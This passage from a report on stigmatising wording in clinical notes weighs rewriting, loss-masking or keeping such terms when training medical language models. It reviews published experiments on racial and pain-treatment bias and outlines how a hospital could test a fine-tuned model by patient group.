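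Rewriting works best for set phrases. The five most common terms in the data Sethi and colleagues used were "etoh abuse", "alcohol abuse", "alcoholic cirrhosis", "alcoholism" and "polysubstance abuse". Simple substitution could handle most of these if clinicians approve each replacement. New York's public hospitals are already replacing "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in templates and screening forms, which also reduces the problem in future notes.

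Judgments are harder to rewrite. The study of settings gives an example of a patient who "refused to cooperate again despite multiple reminders". Its neutral example is a patient who "declined the procedure after risks and benefits were discussed". Rewriting the first as the second would invent a discussion of risks and benefits. Huang and colleagues also found that models did poorly at rewriting stigmatising notes, so clinicians need to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

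There may be no single neutral version of a note. Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter argue in *From Context to Care* (2025) that communities, and people within them, disagree about which wording is respectful. They also describe an invented note in which a patient uses tobacco in cultural ceremonies and receives a warning about the dangers of smoking. The note contains no word listed as stigmatising, but it could stigmatise the ceremony, and replacing words would not fix that. A hospital should ask the patients concerned before it chooses replacements.

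Labelling keeps the whole note. The developer can mark the stigmatising words and leave them out of the training loss, as Wang, Finlayson and colleagues did with toxic text. A false alarm then removes a few words from the loss rather than a whole note from the training data, so this option is the least affected by a poor detector. However, the evidence for it comes from Reddit comments, and it may not stop a model from treating a patient as less credible when a note contains those words.

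Keeping the original wording is right for training a detector, which needs examples of both stigmatising and neutral language. It is also the safest choice when nobody can tell whether a word is a judgment or a clinical finding.

A hospital could combine these options in one collection:

| In the note | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Etoh abuse" in a list of diagnoses | Replace with an approved term | The fact stays the same |
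| "He" for a patient the note calls a transgender woman | Correct the pronoun | The note contains the right information |
| "Claims he takes his insulin" | Change to "says", unless the note gives a reason for doubt | The doubt may have no basis |
| "Noncompliant with insulin" | Keep, but leave the word out of the loss | The missed doses matter, and the reason is unknown |
| "Combative" after a head injury | Keep | It may be a symptom |
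| A paragraph copied from an earlier note | Drop the copy | The original remains |

These choices suit a model that will write notes. For a model that only predicts an outcome, such as a return to hospital, leaving words out of a text-prediction loss would make no difference, because the model isn't learning to write. The developer would have to rewrite the words or test whether they distort the model's predictions.

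### Training with and without the wording

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned the same language model on clinical notes with and without the stigmatising ones. Liu and colleagues came closest. They trained a model from scratch to predict deaths in intensive care from 566,597 notes in MIMIC-III, then trained it again after deleting a list of 33 words and phrases from the notes. At least one of these appeared in 21.5% of the notes, partly because the list includes common words such as "compliant", "user" and "narcotics".

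The clearest result came from notes written in the first 24 hours of intensive care. The table gives macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. For the last row, the researchers deleted the words only from notes by clinicians who shared patients with many colleagues.

| Training notes | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.1 | 61.1 | −3.0 |
| All listed words deleted | 63.8 | 63.7 | −0.1 |
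| Deleted only for well-connected clinicians | 64.0 | 68.7 | +4.7 |

Deleting all the words almost closed the gap between Black and White patients and lowered average recall by only 0.9 points, from 62.1% to 61.2%. On notes from the whole stay, the gap was only 0.7 points before any words were deleted.

Liu and colleagues recommend the version in the last row as the better way to reach racial equity. It gave the best score for Black patients, but it replaced a gap of 3.0 points with one of 4.7 in the other direction. Such a large swing from changing which words they deleted suggests that the scores are unstable. Notes on Black patients made up only 7% of the collection, and the researchers report no confidence intervals. They also didn't train a model with random words deleted, which would show whether deleting any words has a similar effect.

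Another of their tests separates race from wording. They added a sentence to every test note and measured the share of fatal cases that the original model recognised:

| Added sentence | Fatal cases recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Patient is Caucasian | 46.0% |
| Patient is African American | 40.6% |
| Patient is Caucasian and has a history of drug abuse | 41.4% |
| Patient is African American and has a history of drug abuse | 36.6% |

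The drug history lowered recognition by 4.6 points for patients described as White and 4.1 for those described as Black, so it harmed both groups about equally. The gap between them came from the race label. These figures don't support Liu and colleagues' interpretation that stigmatising language disadvantages Black patients in particular. "History of drug abuse" also adds a medical fact, so the drop isn't due to wording alone.

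Removing stigmatising words from a hospital's notes may have less effect on a pretrained model that the hospital fine-tunes to write notes than on a mortality predictor trained from scratch, because the pretrained model was already trained on web text that contains these words.

### Medical text without patient notes

A developer might try to avoid the problem by training on published medical text instead of patient notes. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues at the Abu Dhabi company M42 tested models trained on such text in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025). They built a corpus of 89 billion tokens from journal articles, abstracts, clinical guidelines and medical reference sites, then trained three small models from scratch on it and three on each of two general web corpora, FineWeb and SlimPajama.

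The researchers adapted exam questions about patients in pain and made versions that stated the patient's ethnicity, gender or age. They compared the probability each model assigned to various painkillers with and without that detail. A group's score is the number of drugs that became significantly more probable minus the number that became significantly less probable.

Models trained on either kind of text were biased, but in different directions. Those trained on the medical corpus tended to favour more painkillers for Black and Asian patients, while those trained on web text tended to favour fewer opioids for them. For elderly patients, the medical models tended to favour fewer opioids and the web models more pain relief. The medical models also made opioids more probable for children.

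These results show that professional text isn't neutral, but they provide little evidence about stigmatising wording. The corpora differ in almost every way, and models with different designs sometimes showed different biases after training on the same text. The score counts drugs without measuring the size of each change, and it compares results with those for a patient whose group is unstated, not with correct treatment. The largest model had 179 million parameters, far fewer than one a hospital would use, and Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of the effects to shrink in larger models.

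### Testing the fine-tuned model by group

A hospital can run the missing experiment itself, because fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining. It would fine-tune the same model on several versions of its notes:

1. the original notes
2. the notes after rewriting and labelling
3. the notes with every flagged note dropped
4. the notes with an equal number of random notes dropped, matched for length

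The last version controls for having less data, and each version needs several training runs.

The developer should put all of a patient's notes in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a paragraph copied from one note to another may appear in both. Xue and colleagues split their data by note, so their scores may be somewhat too high.

To test the model's writing, the developer can count stigmatising terms per 1,000 words in its drafts. To test how it responds to what it reads, the developer can give it pairs of notes that differ only in wording. Both tests are needed because a model might stop writing "noncompliant" and still recommend weaker pain relief after reading the word in a note. To test how well the model does its job, the developer should compare error rates by race, sex, age, gender identity, housing and diagnosis, since the New York figures show that an audit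 by race alone could miss the patients most affected.

Some of these groups will be small. A test needs about 90 neutral notes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Xue and colleagues found, 26% against 10%. Smaller gaps need many more notes, and a hospital with too few patients in a group may have to pool its results with other hospitals.
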